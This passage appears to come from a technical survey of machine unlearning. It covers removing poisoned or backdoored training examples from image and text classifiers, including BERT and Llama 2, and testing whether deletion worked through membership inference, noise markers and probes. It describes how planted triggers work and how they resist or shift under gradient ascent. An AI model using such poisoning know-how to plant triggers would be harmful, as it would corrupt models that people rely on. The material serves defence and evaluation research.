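Further training on the retain set did repair much of the damage from attacks on general accuracy. After Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 750 images to make an image classifier less accurate overall, it classified 81.7% of test images correctly. Ten more epochs on the retain set raised this to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for the retrained model. But the same method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs.

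They offer two hypotheses about why unlearning fails. The first is that altered examples shift the model further than clean ones do, so undoing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a clean ResNet-18 and measured

$$\lVert \theta(D) - \theta(D\setminus F)\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute changes in its weights when they deleted a forget set $F$ from the data $D$ and retrained. The classifier has only one best solution, so random differences between training runs do not affect the distance. Deleting altered images changed the weights far more than deleting the same number of random clean images, up to 384 of each.

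The linear model used earlier to analyse gradient ascent behaves the same way. With the same penalty on large weights ($\lambda = 0.01$), deleting 100 of 1,000 Spielberg reviews should lower the weight on the name from 1.75 to 1.69. The weight on a planted word that occurs only in the 100 deleted reviews should fall from $W(1) \approx 0.57$ to zero, a change more than nine times as large.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' second hypothesis proposes that altered examples move the model in directions that clean training does not. They tested this on an artificial regression task with 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, only the first 50 of which were informative. They added 1,000 altered examples and found that the steps of ordinary training on clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed to undo their effect. For comparison, they deleted 3,200 clean examples, a number chosen so that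 the change needed would be the same overall size.

The design makes this result likely. Clean examples hardly varied in the other 950 features, so training on them barely affected the corresponding weights, while the attack could change its own examples without limit. Still, the same thing happens to the planted word in the linear model. No retained review contains it, so the error on the retain set doesn't depend on its weight $w$, and only the penalty shrinks it. After $k$ training steps of size $\eta$,

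$$w_k = (1-\eta\lambda)^k\, w_0.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a thousand steps lower the weight from 0.57 to 0.21, but without a penalty it would stay at 0.57.

Some evidence also comes from language models. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that planting a trigger distinctively changes the trigger word's embedding, the numbers that represent the word inside the model, and that the attack depends heavily on those numbers. Training a classifier on reviews that never use the word should change them little. *UPGP* (2026) deliberately uses the separate directions, removing triggers by moving the weights only where the gradients of normal examples vanish. This lowered the attacks' average success rate by 96 percentage points while preserving performance on the main task.

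However, the second hypothesis cannot explain all the failures. It accounts for methods that train only on clean data, but gradient ascent uses the altered reviews and also failed on GPT-2. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that ascent on genuine triggered examples can work well on CLIP, a model that links images and text. But it was unstable and often went too far, so that it removed the trigger but greatly reduced accuracy on clean data. Ascent may therefore change the model in a useful direction but fail because it has no stopping point. The two tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues cannot settle this for sentiment data, because both used linear models, one on image features and the other on artificial data.

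Planted and natural cues therefore need nearly opposite treatment. Further training on the retain set leaves Spielberg's name with about the right influence but barely changes the influence of a planted word. Gradient ascent can weaken the planted word's influence, but it also wrongly weakens the name's.

### When ascent reverses the trigger

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that ascent taken too far can tie the trigger to a different class instead of neutralising it, which they call trigger shifting. They tested text classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT and Llama 2.

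They prove that with two classes, ascent on one class is equivalent to ordinary training on the other, which fits the earlier comparison with flipped labels. For a single text, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the planted label. Ascent lowers $\ln p$, while training on the opposite label lowers $-\ln(1-p)$, and the gradients of the two are related by

$$\nabla \ln p = \frac{1-p}{p}\;\nabla\big[-\ln(1-p)\big].$$

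Moving towards the opposite label helps at first. A typical attack on sentiment data adds the trigger to hostile reviews and labels them positive, so the opposite label is correct. But the error can grow without limit, and the clean reviews do not contain the trigger, so they do not prevent the model from eventually associating the trigger itself with hostile reviews.

An invented example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose the other words in a review add 2 to the log-odds of "positive" if the review is favourable and subtract 2 if it is hostile. The trigger adds its own weight to this total.

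| Weight of the trigger | Hostile reviews called positive | Favourable reviews called negative | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 (as planted) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 (removed) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| −6 (shifted) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The usual measure, the label flip rate, counts only how often the trigger still produces the planted label. It is zero in both of the last two rows, so Zhao, Xie and colleagues put the trigger into test texts of every class and compare the model's accuracy on them with a retrained model's.

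With more than two classes, gradient ascent can shift the trigger's association from the planted class to any of the others. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, use the gradient to explain which class it shifts to. Ascent lowers the planted class's score at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is that class's current probability, and raises every other class's score at a rate equal to its own current probability. If the planted class has 90% and three others have 6%, 3% and 1%, the score of the class with 6% rises fastest, so its lead over the other two grows. According to Zhao, Xie and colleagues, the classes compete until the trigger becomes tied to one of them.

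Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA) weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model. Chapagain and colleagues replace ascent with TICU, which inserts the suspected trigger into clean texts and trains the model to produce the same prediction and a similar internal representation with and without the trigger.

They tested TICU on SST-2, the film-review sentences used earlier for in-context unlearning, and compared it with the best earlier method in each setting, which was either RGA or NPO, a more stable method related to gradient ascent. The table shows three of the settings. The percentages of favourable sentences called negative are calculated from the reported figures, assuming that the test set has equal numbers of favourable and hostile sentences and that "positive" is the planted label.

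| Model and trigger | Method | Hostile called positive | Favourable called negative | Accuracy with the trigger | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, rare sentence structure | NPO | 6% | 60% | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2, rare sentence structure | TICU | 20% | 21% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | RGA | 4% | 27% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| BERT, fixed phrase | TICU | 12% | 8% | 90.4% | 89.4% |
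| Llama 2, rare word | NPO | 7% | 3% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2, rare word | TICU | 10% | 4% | 93.3% | 96.1% |

NPO does much better than TICU on label flip rate in the first setting, but in at least some runs it seems to have taught the model to treat the sentence structure as a sign of a negative review. The 66.9% accuracy is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. A label flip rate of zero would be the wrong target, since even the retrained model got only 79% of these sentences right, presumably because the rewritten sentences are harder to judge. RGA may also shift the trigger somewhat in the second setting, although it was designed to prevent this.

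TICU did best in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but NPO came closer to retraining when the trigger was a rare word. TICU is also suitable only for cues that the model should ignore completely. Using it on Spielberg's name would remove the feature, which is more than a request to delete 100 reviews requires.

### When some altered examples remain

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method the full list of altered reviews, but a company that discovers an attack will rarely have such a list. Chapagain and colleagues had to search automatically for suspicious examples before using TICU, and did not measure how many the search missed.

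In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how much these gaps matter. They altered 1% of the training images in several datasets and gave each unlearning method a random share of the altered images, from 10% to 100%. Retraining without the known altered images did not remove the harmful effects, even when 80% of them were known.

On CIFAR-10, 1% of the training data is 500 images, so finding 80% of them leaves 100, or 0.2% of the data. The researchers saw similar trends when they altered only 0.2% of the images in the first place, so the leftover images were probably enough to plant the trigger again by themselves.

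The linear model behaves the same way on text. Suppose a planted word occurs in 100 of 10,000 reviews, always with a positive label, and the company finds 80 of those 100. With a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.0001$), retraining without those 80 lowers the weight on the word from 3.39 to 2.21, so deleting 80% of the reviews containing the word removes only 35% of its weight.

Retraining is still the right standard for removing the influence of those 80 reviews, but no longer for removing the trigger. Goel and colleagues call the second task corrective unlearning. They score a method by its accuracy against the correct labels on new inputs that the alteration affects, and separately by its accuracy on everything else. Corrective unlearning is close to what Triantafillou and colleagues call "unlearning", as opposed to "untraining".

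One existing method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), had some success. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole. SSD doesn't train the model on the retain set, so the model can't relearn the trigger from undiscovered altered images there. It removed a simple visual trigger when only 10% of the altered images were known, but overall test accuracy dropped significantly. It failed completely when the alteration swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed on their own altered data even with a complete list of the altered examples, and they attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks.

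Incomplete knowledge of the trigger also makes a backdoor harder to remove. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched image models for alternative patterns that set off the same wrong output, then trained the models on images with those patterns and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks discussed still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### Moving the trigger into spare neurons

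Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, argue that what matters is both the share of altered examples found and their regularity, meaning how much they have in common. Randomly mislabelled images have little in common, so any that remain mostly harm the model's answers on those same images. Images with a trigger have a lot in common, and a few of them can teach the model to react to the trigger wherever it appears. This is why retraining fails more suddenly on triggers than on random mislabelling when the list of altered examples is incomplete.

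It also creates a dilemma. Training on the retain set brings the trigger back, but avoiding the retain set leaves the model less accurate, as with SSD. REM accepts that the trigger will come back and tries to control where the model stores it:

1. It adds new neurons, with random weights, to the trained network.
2. It cleans the original part of the network with a method that does not use the retain set.
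3. It trains on the retain set to restore accuracy, with a loss and a masking scheme that steer what the model learns from undiscovered altered examples into the new neurons.
4. It removes the new neurons or switches them off.

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM with random mislabelling, swapped classes and triggers, with 10% to 100% of the altered images known. They used two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Only REM performed strongly across the whole range, and every other method failed badly in some part of it. The experiments did not include text, where a trigger can be an ordinary word that the model also needs for other purposes.

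REM might suit a company that has found only part of a paid review campaign, but it could be wrong for an ordinary deletion request. After one user's 100 Spielberg reviews are deleted, the other 900 still support nearly the same link, as the undiscovered altered reviews in a paid campaign would, so REM might remove a link that should stay.

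## How to tell whether the examples were removed

Removal is harder to test for Spielberg's name than for a planted trigger, because the classifier should still react to the name after the deletion. It should lose only what it learned from the user's 100 reviews and could not have learned from the rest. Researchers can check for traces of that information in several ways, but a cue shared by the retained reviews affects all of them.

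### Accuracy on the deleted reviews

The easiest test is to count how many deleted reviews the model still classifies correctly. The model can classify some of them correctly from the director's name and the rest of the wording, even if it hasn't memorized them, so its accuracy should match that of a model retrained without those reviews rather than fall to zero.

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's overall accuracy exactly and still retain examples it was meant to lose. Suppose the retrained model gets 93 of the 95 favourable reviews right and 2 of the 5 hostile ones. A method that weakens the model's reliance on the name but leaves the hostile reviews memorised might produce a model that gets 90 favourable reviews and all 5 hostile ones right. Both models score 95%, although the second retains the reviews that were most important to remove. Reporting accuracy separately for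 the two groups would reveal this.

When the request covers a whole class, a model can reach almost the same accuracy as a retrained model without losing anything it learned. Zheng and colleagues did this by subtracting 15 from one class's offset in the final layer. They call this offset a bias, but it is a model parameter unrelated to dataset bias. The subtraction took 0.018 seconds, compared with 1,972 seconds for retraining.

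Inspecting the offsets exposes the trick, but the test should not require an unchanged offset, because retraining without a class's examples also lowers that class's offset. In ordinary training, an example with label $y$ raises the offset of class $y$ in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers the offset of every other class $k$ in proportion to $p_k$, the probability the model gives to class $k$. Training therefore only lowers the offset of a class with no examples.

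The gap between the forgotten class's offset and the average of the others, inferred from the reported scores, was 0.03 in the original model, 0.16 after retraining, 0.64 after SCRUB and 15 after the subtraction. Zheng and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, and one of their methods brings it to 0.03, which is slightly too small if retraining is the standard.

Deleting 100 of 10,000 reviews should barely change either offset in a sentiment classifier. If an unlearning method changes one noticeably, predictions will also shift on reviews that never mention Spielberg. The company can easily check for this shift.

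### One threshold for every example

Standard membership inference flags an example as training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold $\tau$, which is the same for all examples. After exact unlearning, it should flag deleted and unseen examples equally often for any $\tau$.

But it may also do so when nothing has been unlearned. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes "false memory", in which unseen texts from the same source resemble the training texts so closely that a model responds to them as if it had been trained on them. A strong shared cue should make this worse, because the model would respond to a new favourable Spielberg review as it does to a deleted one.

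The favourable and hostile Oscar reviews from earlier show what a single threshold can miss. The table gives invented values for the model's error on each after an unlearning method has made it only partly forget them.

| Deleted review | Original model | Partly unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Hostile | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.90 |

The model's error on the hostile review is 0.80, less than half of what would be expected for an unseen hostile review, so the model clearly retains something of it. But 0.80 is still far above 0.11, a normal error for an unseen favourable review. A threshold high enough to flag the hostile review as retained would also flag nearly every unseen favourable review.

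The unseen reviews need to contain the same cue as the deleted Oscar reviews, with the same mix of opinions. If the tester uses unseen reviews of all kinds, the cue alone may give the deleted reviews a lower error, and even a model retrained without them could fail the test.

Studies of ordinary trained models confirm that shortcuts make membership tests uneven. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) examined minority groups for which a shortcut misleads the model. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the most exposed group was about ten times as vulnerable to membership inference as the least exposed. The study concludes that testing a whole dataset at once is misleading when such shortcuts are present.

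Examples with rare cues are also easier to identify as training data. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that membership inference was generally more accurate on examples with a spurious cue when only a few training examples contained that cue. So the same test could work well on the user's hostile reviews, or on reviews containing a word that only this user writes, and be nearly useless on the user's other reviews.

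### A separate test for each example

A better test compares each example with itself. It estimates how a model would treat this particular review after unlearning it, and how a model would treat it without ever having seen it. The usual procedure is a version of the likelihood-ratio attack:

1. Draw a new training set from the same kind of data, add the example $x$, train a model and unlearn $x$.
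2. Train another model on the same set without $x$.
3. Repeat this many times and record each model's score on $x$, such as the log-odds it gives to the correct label.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the models that never saw $x$.

If the model under test gives $x$ the score $s$, the statistic is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{unlearned}},\ \sigma_{\text{unlearned}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{unseen}},\ \sigma_{\text{unseen}}^2)}.$$

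A value well above 1 means that the score is more typical of a model that once trained on $x$.

For the hostile Oscar review, suppose models that never saw it give the correct label a 15% chance on average (log-odds of −1.73), models that unlearned it give 50% (log-odds of 0), and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the model under test gives 45%, the ratio is about 6, so the test finds the trace that the single threshold missed. For the favourable review, the averages are 90% and 92%, so there is almost no trace to find, and a score at the 92% average gives a ratio of only 1.05.

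A shared cue mostly cancels out of this comparison, since both groups of models learn it from the other reviews. It cancels only if the extra training sets contain the cue as often as the company's data. The test also handles one example at a time, so it can underestimate what the model learned from 100 reviews by the same writer together.

The main drawback is the amount of training required. In the version that Du and colleagues describe, each round involves training two models and running the unlearning method once. Testing 100 reviews with 64 rounds each would take 12,800 training runs, even though the company chose unlearning to avoid a single retraining run. Testers can train far fewer models by leaving many examples out of each one, but Pawelczyk and colleagues say this still takes hundreds or thousands of models.

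Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, used per-example tests on an image classifier and on the language model PaLM 2. Methods that looked safe under a single threshold often produced models easy to distinguish from retrained ones. Unlearning made some of the deleted examples harder to detect and others easier. Two leading methods of the time also made more than half of the retained examples easier to detect.

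That last effect matters for the 900 retained Spielberg reviews, although these experiments did not vary a shared cue. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the usual per-example test simulates only deleted and unseen examples, so a tester has to add retained examples to check them too.

### Two-class text with deliberately wrong labels

Du and colleagues argue that even per-example tests are too lenient when the tester picks ordinary examples, because a model can often predict those without having seen them. Their test, U-LiRA+, adds mislabeled texts to the training data and then unlearns them. A model is unlikely to predict these wrong labels unless it trained on them.

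They tested this on comments written by GPT-4-based agents. One dataset labels the supposed author of each comment as young or old, and the other as having a low or high income. They made new datasets so that the texts could not have been in the language models' pretraining data. Each unlearning request covered 1% of the data.

On the age data, with the language model OPT-1.3b, the older per-example test detected 21.01% of the chosen texts before unlearning and 1.63% after gradient ascent, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen texts. Ascent therefore seemed to have worked, but with U-LiRA+ the detection rate after ascent was 17.23%. In the worst settings, it was above 70%.

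This is good evidence that ascent does not reproduce retraining on two-class text, but it comes from a worst case. A wrongly labelled text resembles an extreme bias-conflicting review, in which nearly every word points to the other label. Most of a user's Spielberg reviews are not like that. The likelihood ratio also responds to any difference from retraining, including ascent that has gone too far, so the 17% may not all be remaining memory of the removed texts. Du and colleagues did not measure or vary a shortcut, and their labels are not sentiment labels.

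They also studied an attacker who can query the model both before and after the deletion. Retraining gave the least protection against this attacker. In one setting, the attacker could correctly identify about 27 texts with a single mistake after retraining, compared with at most 22 after any approximate method. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found a similar pattern on SST5, a five-grade sentiment dataset. Its attack sorts examples into deleted, retained and unseen, and its F1 score on the deleted ones was 71% after retraining but 56% after gradient ascent.

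An attacker with only the retrained model cannot tell deleted examples from unseen ones, so the SST5 attack presumably also uses the original model. Attacks that use both models measure a real risk of releasing both, but they are a poor measure of removal because retraining, the ideal method, fails them.

### Noise as a private marker

Pawelczyk and colleagues developed a sensitive test that needs much less computation. Before training, they added Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\epsilon$ to the numerical inputs of 1.5% of the examples, drawing it separately for each example and keeping a record of it. The noise is unrelated to the label, so it has little effect on accuracy, but training on it leaves a faint trace in the weights.

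To look for the trace, they take the clean version of an example and calculate $g$, the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the model's error fastest. They then measure how well this direction lines up with the recorded noise:

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}.$$

If the noise had no influence on the model, $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In models trained on the noise, $I$ had nearly the same distribution, but with its mean $\mu$ shifted above 0.

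The trace in a single example is weak. With $\mu = 0.4$, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of untouched examples catches only 2.7% of the noisy ones. Averaging over many noisy examples makes the trace unmistakable. In IMDb, 1.5% of the 25,000 reviews is 375 reviews, and an average over 375 values has a standard error of about 0.05, so a mean of 0.4 is almost eight standard errors from zero.

Most unlearning methods looked successful under the one-threshold test, but the noise test still detected traces after all of them. None of the eight methods fully removed the noise from the ResNet-18 image classifier, and none of the seven tried on GPT-2 with IMDb reviews matched retraining. SCRUB failed completely against the trigger word but reduced the trace of the noise in GPT-2.

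Shortcuts barely interfere with this test. No retained review contains the same noise, so the company knows the correct result is zero without retraining a model. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure changes to a shared cue, so a method could remove the effect of the noise while badly distorting the effect of Spielberg's name. The company also has to add the noise before training, so it can't use the test for a deletion request about a model it has already trained without it.

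### Looking inside the model

All these tests measure the model's outputs or its error. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs on every example and still represent the deleted examples differently. They show this by adding something to the internal representation that has no effect on the final layer's output.

Their linear probe shows why a test for such hidden information needs a baseline. They removed the class "airplane" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer on all ten classes. The new layer recognised 98% of the airplanes when built on the original model and 45% when built on a model retrained without airplanes. Features learned from ships and birds evidently help to recognise airplanes, so the retrained model's 45% is a better target for probe accuracy than zero.

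| Model | Airplanes recognised by its own final layer | Airplanes recognised by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Relabelling (Amnesiac) | 0% | 74.7% |

The 45% also depends on how the models were trained. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 models from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which may have supplied some of the useful features. A tester therefore has to run the probe each time on a model retrained with the same settings.

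For the Spielberg reviews, the baseline probe score would be close to the maximum. A model retrained on the other 9,900 reviews still represents favourable and hostile opinions, and 900 of those reviews mention Spielberg, so probes for either the opinion or the name should succeed. A successful probe would therefore be almost no help in telling whether the company had removed the 100 reviews.

Further training can also show whether a model has kept information about deleted examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) unlearned individual images until accuracy on them was about 50%, the same as for a model retrained without them. They then trained the unlearned and retrained models further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the deleted images rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but stayed at 50% in the retrained one, so the unlearned models must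 have kept a lot of information about those images.

A shared cue also complicates this test. If unlearning has weakened the link between Spielberg's name and positive reviews too much, training on the 900 retained reviews will rightly restore it, and the model will again classify the deleted favourable reviews correctly. Recovery suggests hidden memory of the deleted reviews only if it exceeds that of a retrained model given the same extra training. The hostile reviews should be the most informative, because relearning the link makes predictions on them worse.

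### Can a removed shortcut come back?

When the goal is to remove a shortcut but keep the examples, a probe can show that the model still represents the cue, but not whether the classifier could still use it. *Association Restoration Test*, cited earlier for its Waterbirds results, checks whether the classifier could do so in three steps.

First, the test finds the direction of the shortcut cue. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the cue is gender. Within each hair colour $c$, the test averages the representations of men and women separately, then scales the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get the direction $u_c$. It also removes half of any overlap with the direction that separates the hair colours. Second, the test drops the direction if the two groups are poorly separated or either group has fewer than 20 images.

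Third, it amplifies what remains of the cue. If $h$ is the representation of an image and $\mu_c$ the average for its hair colour, the new representation is

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big(u_c \cdot (h - \mu_c)\big)\,u_c.$$

The default $\beta = 2$ triples the image's distance from the average along $u_c$. The original final layer then classifies $h'$. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

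| Model on CelebA | Before restoration | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.7% | 13.9% |
| Retrained on balanced data | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| Descent-ascent against the shortcut | 81.8% | 46.1% |

Descent-ascent was as good as training on balanced data by the usual measure, but more than 30 points worse after restoration. Three standard methods for reducing shortcuts also lost 24 to 27 points. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect, as on Waterbirds.

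However, the result depends heavily on how much of the overlap with hair colour is removed. Averaged over the seven methods, the drop on CelebA was 32.2 points with half the overlap removed and 1.9 points with all of it removed. Some dependence is expected, because a cue can change the answer only along directions that the final layer uses. Moving the images along the hair-colour direction also lowered the worst accuracy by 24 points, but it produced few extra errors of the kind the shortcut would cause (1.5 points, against 17.6 for the full test). The test therefore detects something specific to the shortcut, though the size of the drop shouldn't be taken literally.

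The study reports no probe results for the model trained on balanced data, so it is unclear how much of the cue even that model represents. A small drop rules out only this kind of restoration, so a nonlinear change might still bring the shortcut back.

For a deletion request, the right reference is a classifier retrained without the user's 100 reviews, not the balanced model. The retrained classifier still has a working Spielberg shortcut, so amplifying the name should change its answers. The company would have to check that amplifying the name changes the unlearned model's answers by about as much.

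### One result under several tests

Yong and colleagues ran most of these tests on SCRUB after removing airplanes from the CIFAR-10 classifier. Their similarity measure, CKA, compares which images two networks represent as alike, and a value of 1 means the patterns match. Each CKA value in the table is an average over comparisons with ten retrained models.

| Test | Original | Retrained | SCRUB |
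|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on airplanes | 98.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the other classes | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Membership inference score | 81.1% | 26.3% | 40.2% |
| Probe accuracy on airplanes | 98.2% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| CKA on airplanes | 0.580 | 0.800 | 0.517 |
| CKA on the other classes | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.819 |

SCRUB is perfect on accuracy, and its membership score is about three-quarters of the way from the original model's to the retrained model's. A lower score is not necessarily better. Relabelling scored 4.2%, far below the retrained model's 26.3%, and an observer could take a score that low as a sign that someone had tampered with the class.

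Unlearning can scramble a class's representations without arranging them as retraining would, so the probe and CKA can give different results. SCRUB left about as much usable information on airplanes as retraining does, as measured by the probe, but its representations were less similar to the retrained models' under CKA than the original model's were. The gap in CKA is too large to be chance, since pairs of the ten retrained models had CKA values of about 0.78 to 0.84 on airplanes. KLoM, used earlier to judge gradient ascent, similarly compares a model with a group of retrained models, but uses outputs instead of representations.

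Yong and colleagues then trained the models further on just five airplane images. SCRUB recognised at least 90% of test airplanes again after 4 or 5 epochs, while the retrained models that reached 90% needed 44 to 48. But SCRUB's accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to 0%, as it would if the model called every image an airplane, so its fast recovery is not strong evidence of hidden memory. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, SCRUB also left an unusually low offset for the forgotten class, so the five images may have done little more than raise that offset.

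Together, the tests suggest that SCRUB removed the class from the model's answers, along with most of the information about it that a simple probe can read, but did not produce the model that retraining would have. That may be enough for a company that only lets customers query the classifier, but it is weaker assurance if the company also shares the weights.

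## Methods that take dataset bias into account

CUPID and REM, described earlier, are designed for biased or altered data, but they deal with whole classes and planted triggers, so they don't settle how to unlearn one user's 100 Spielberg reviews. Some methods try to match the results of retraining more closely, regardless of how retraining affects the cue. Others protect or remove particular cues, deliberately producing a model that differs from the retrained one.

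### Estimating what retraining would predict

Datamodel matching, the method proposed in *Attribute-to-Delete*, tackles the missing-targets problem by estimating the targets. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a network's output on one input $x$ from the list of examples in its training set $S'$. The linear version is

$$\hat f_x(S') = \beta_0(x) + \sum_{i \in S'} \beta_i(x),$$

where $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training on example $i$ raises the output on $x$. The method has four steps:

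1. Train many models on random subsets of the data and record their outputs on $x$.
2. Fit the coefficients to these outputs by regression.
3. Take the original model's output on $x$ and subtract the coefficients of all the deleted examples.
4. Repeat this for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tune the original model until its outputs match the estimates.

For the memorised hostile Oscar review described earlier, the original model gives the correct label log-odds of 2.94, a probability of 95%. Suppose that training on the review itself added 4.90 to the log-odds and that training on the other deleted reviews, most of them favourable, subtracted 0.23. The target is then $2.94 - 4.90 + 0.23 = -1.73$, a probability of 15%, which is what retraining would give. A favourable review gets a different target, so the method doesn't need a single stopping point for every review.

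The influence of deleted examples on each other matters when they have something in common. Ignoring it and using only each example's effect on itself (its memorisation score) did not worsen the estimates for random forget sets, but it did for non-random ones, especially for the worst-handled images. A user's Spielberg reviews are not a random set, so memorisation scores alone would probably be inadequate for them.

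The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The researchers first tested the fine-tuning step alone by giving it the true outputs of retrained models. It came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Estimated outputs worked nearly as well as true ones. The largest remaining errors were on retained images, perhaps because fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting.

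These figures leave out the computation for the datamodels, for which the researchers trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. The owner can reuse the datamodels for later requests. TRAK, a faster way to estimate influence, used a thousandth of the computation, and the resulting method was less accurate but still beat earlier ones. But even the most efficient estimates take at least about as much computation as training the original model, so a company with a single deletion request might as well retrain.

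A linear datamodel adds up the effects of single deletions. As the counting example showed, this can be misleading when a deletion request is large and one-sided. With 900 positive and 100 negative Oscar reviews, deleting one positive review lowers the log-odds of "positive" by about 1/900, and deleting one negative raises them by about 1/100. The table gives the sums of these single effects.

| Deleted Oscar reviews | Retrained prediction | Linear estimate |
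|---|---|---|
| 90 positive, 10 negative | 90% | 90% |
| 80 negative | 97.8% | 95.2% |
| 850 positive | 33% | 78% |

The estimate is right for an ordinary request but misses most of the change in the last row. Coefficients fitted on random subsets would differ somewhat from these, but no fixed set of coefficients could fit every request.

*Attribute-to-Delete* includes no results for text, but its method should suit a classifier with two labels, because it would need to estimate only one output per review.

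### Training on separate shards

Sharded training needs no estimates, because the company retrains every model whose shard held a deleted review. It also illustrates that exact unlearning and removing a shortcut are largely separate problems.

Suppose the company splits its 10,000 reviews at random into ten shards. Each shard has about 100 Spielberg reviews, about 95 of them favourable, so each of the ten models learns the shortcut. Combining their answers corrects mistakes that only a few models make, but not one they all make. In the linear model used earlier, the weight on a cue depends on the share of reviews that contain it. With the same penalty ($\lambda = 0.01$), 100 reviews in a shard of 1,000 give the same weight, 1.75, as 1,000 in 10,000.

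Deleting the user's 100 reviews removes about ten from each shard, and each retrained model learns the link again from the 90 or so left in its shard. This is the correct result, because the remaining 900 reviews still support the link.

If a rare cue, such as a made-up word, occurs in 100 reviews that all sit in one of ten shards, the model for that shard gives it a weight of 1.75 and the other nine models learn nothing about it. The average weight across the ten models is about 0.18, compared with 0.57 in a single model trained on all the data. Deleting the 100 reviews and retraining only that shard's model removes the word's influence completely.

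With 100 shards and random assignment, a request to delete 100 reviews would affect about 63 shards, so it would help to keep each user's reviews in the same shard. Smaller shards also give each model fewer exceptions to learn from, since each of the ten models is trained on only about five hostile Spielberg reviews. *Attribute-to-Delete* notes more generally that methods with guarantees for neural networks tend to lower accuracy significantly, require major changes to training, or both.

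### Keeping features tied to their labels

Choi and Na (2025), in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning*, address the damage that error-raising methods do to shared features. In a classifier that predicts gender from photographs, for example, hair length helps both to identify a person and to predict the label. A method that degrades everything the model has learned about that person will therefore weaken the link between hair length and gender for everyone, an effect they call correlation collapse.

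Their method, DLFD, never trains on the deleted images with wrong labels. It alters retained images so that their internal representations move away from those of the deleted ones, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. It changes each image $x$ by repeating the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,[\,l_{\mathrm{OT}} - \lambda\, l_{\mathrm{CE}}\,]\big).$$

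Here $l_{\mathrm{OT}}$ is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of representations into the other. The classification error $l_{\mathrm{CE}}$ has a minus sign so that the model still assigns the altered image to its class, and its weight $\lambda$ grows during training. Once a membership test suggests that the model has forgotten enough, DLFD switches to ordinary training on the retain set. The whole process takes one epoch.

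The table shows two of the four face-recognition tasks. The forgetting score is the distance between a membership test's accuracy and 50%, so lower is better.

| Method | Age: test accuracy | Age: forgetting score | Gender: test accuracy | Gender: forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% | 0.192 | 90.2% | 0.046 |
| Retrained | 60.5% | 0.077 | 84.9% | 0.015 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.8% | 0.188 | 17.3% | 0.090 |
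| SCRUB | 63.1% | 0.161 | 92.1% | 0.062 |
| DLFD | 61.7% | 0.039 | 90.0% | 0.031 |

DLFD scores best on Choi and Na's combined measure of accuracy and forgetting, but that measure rewards high accuracy rather than closeness to the retrained model. On gender, DLFD is five points more accurate than the retrained model.

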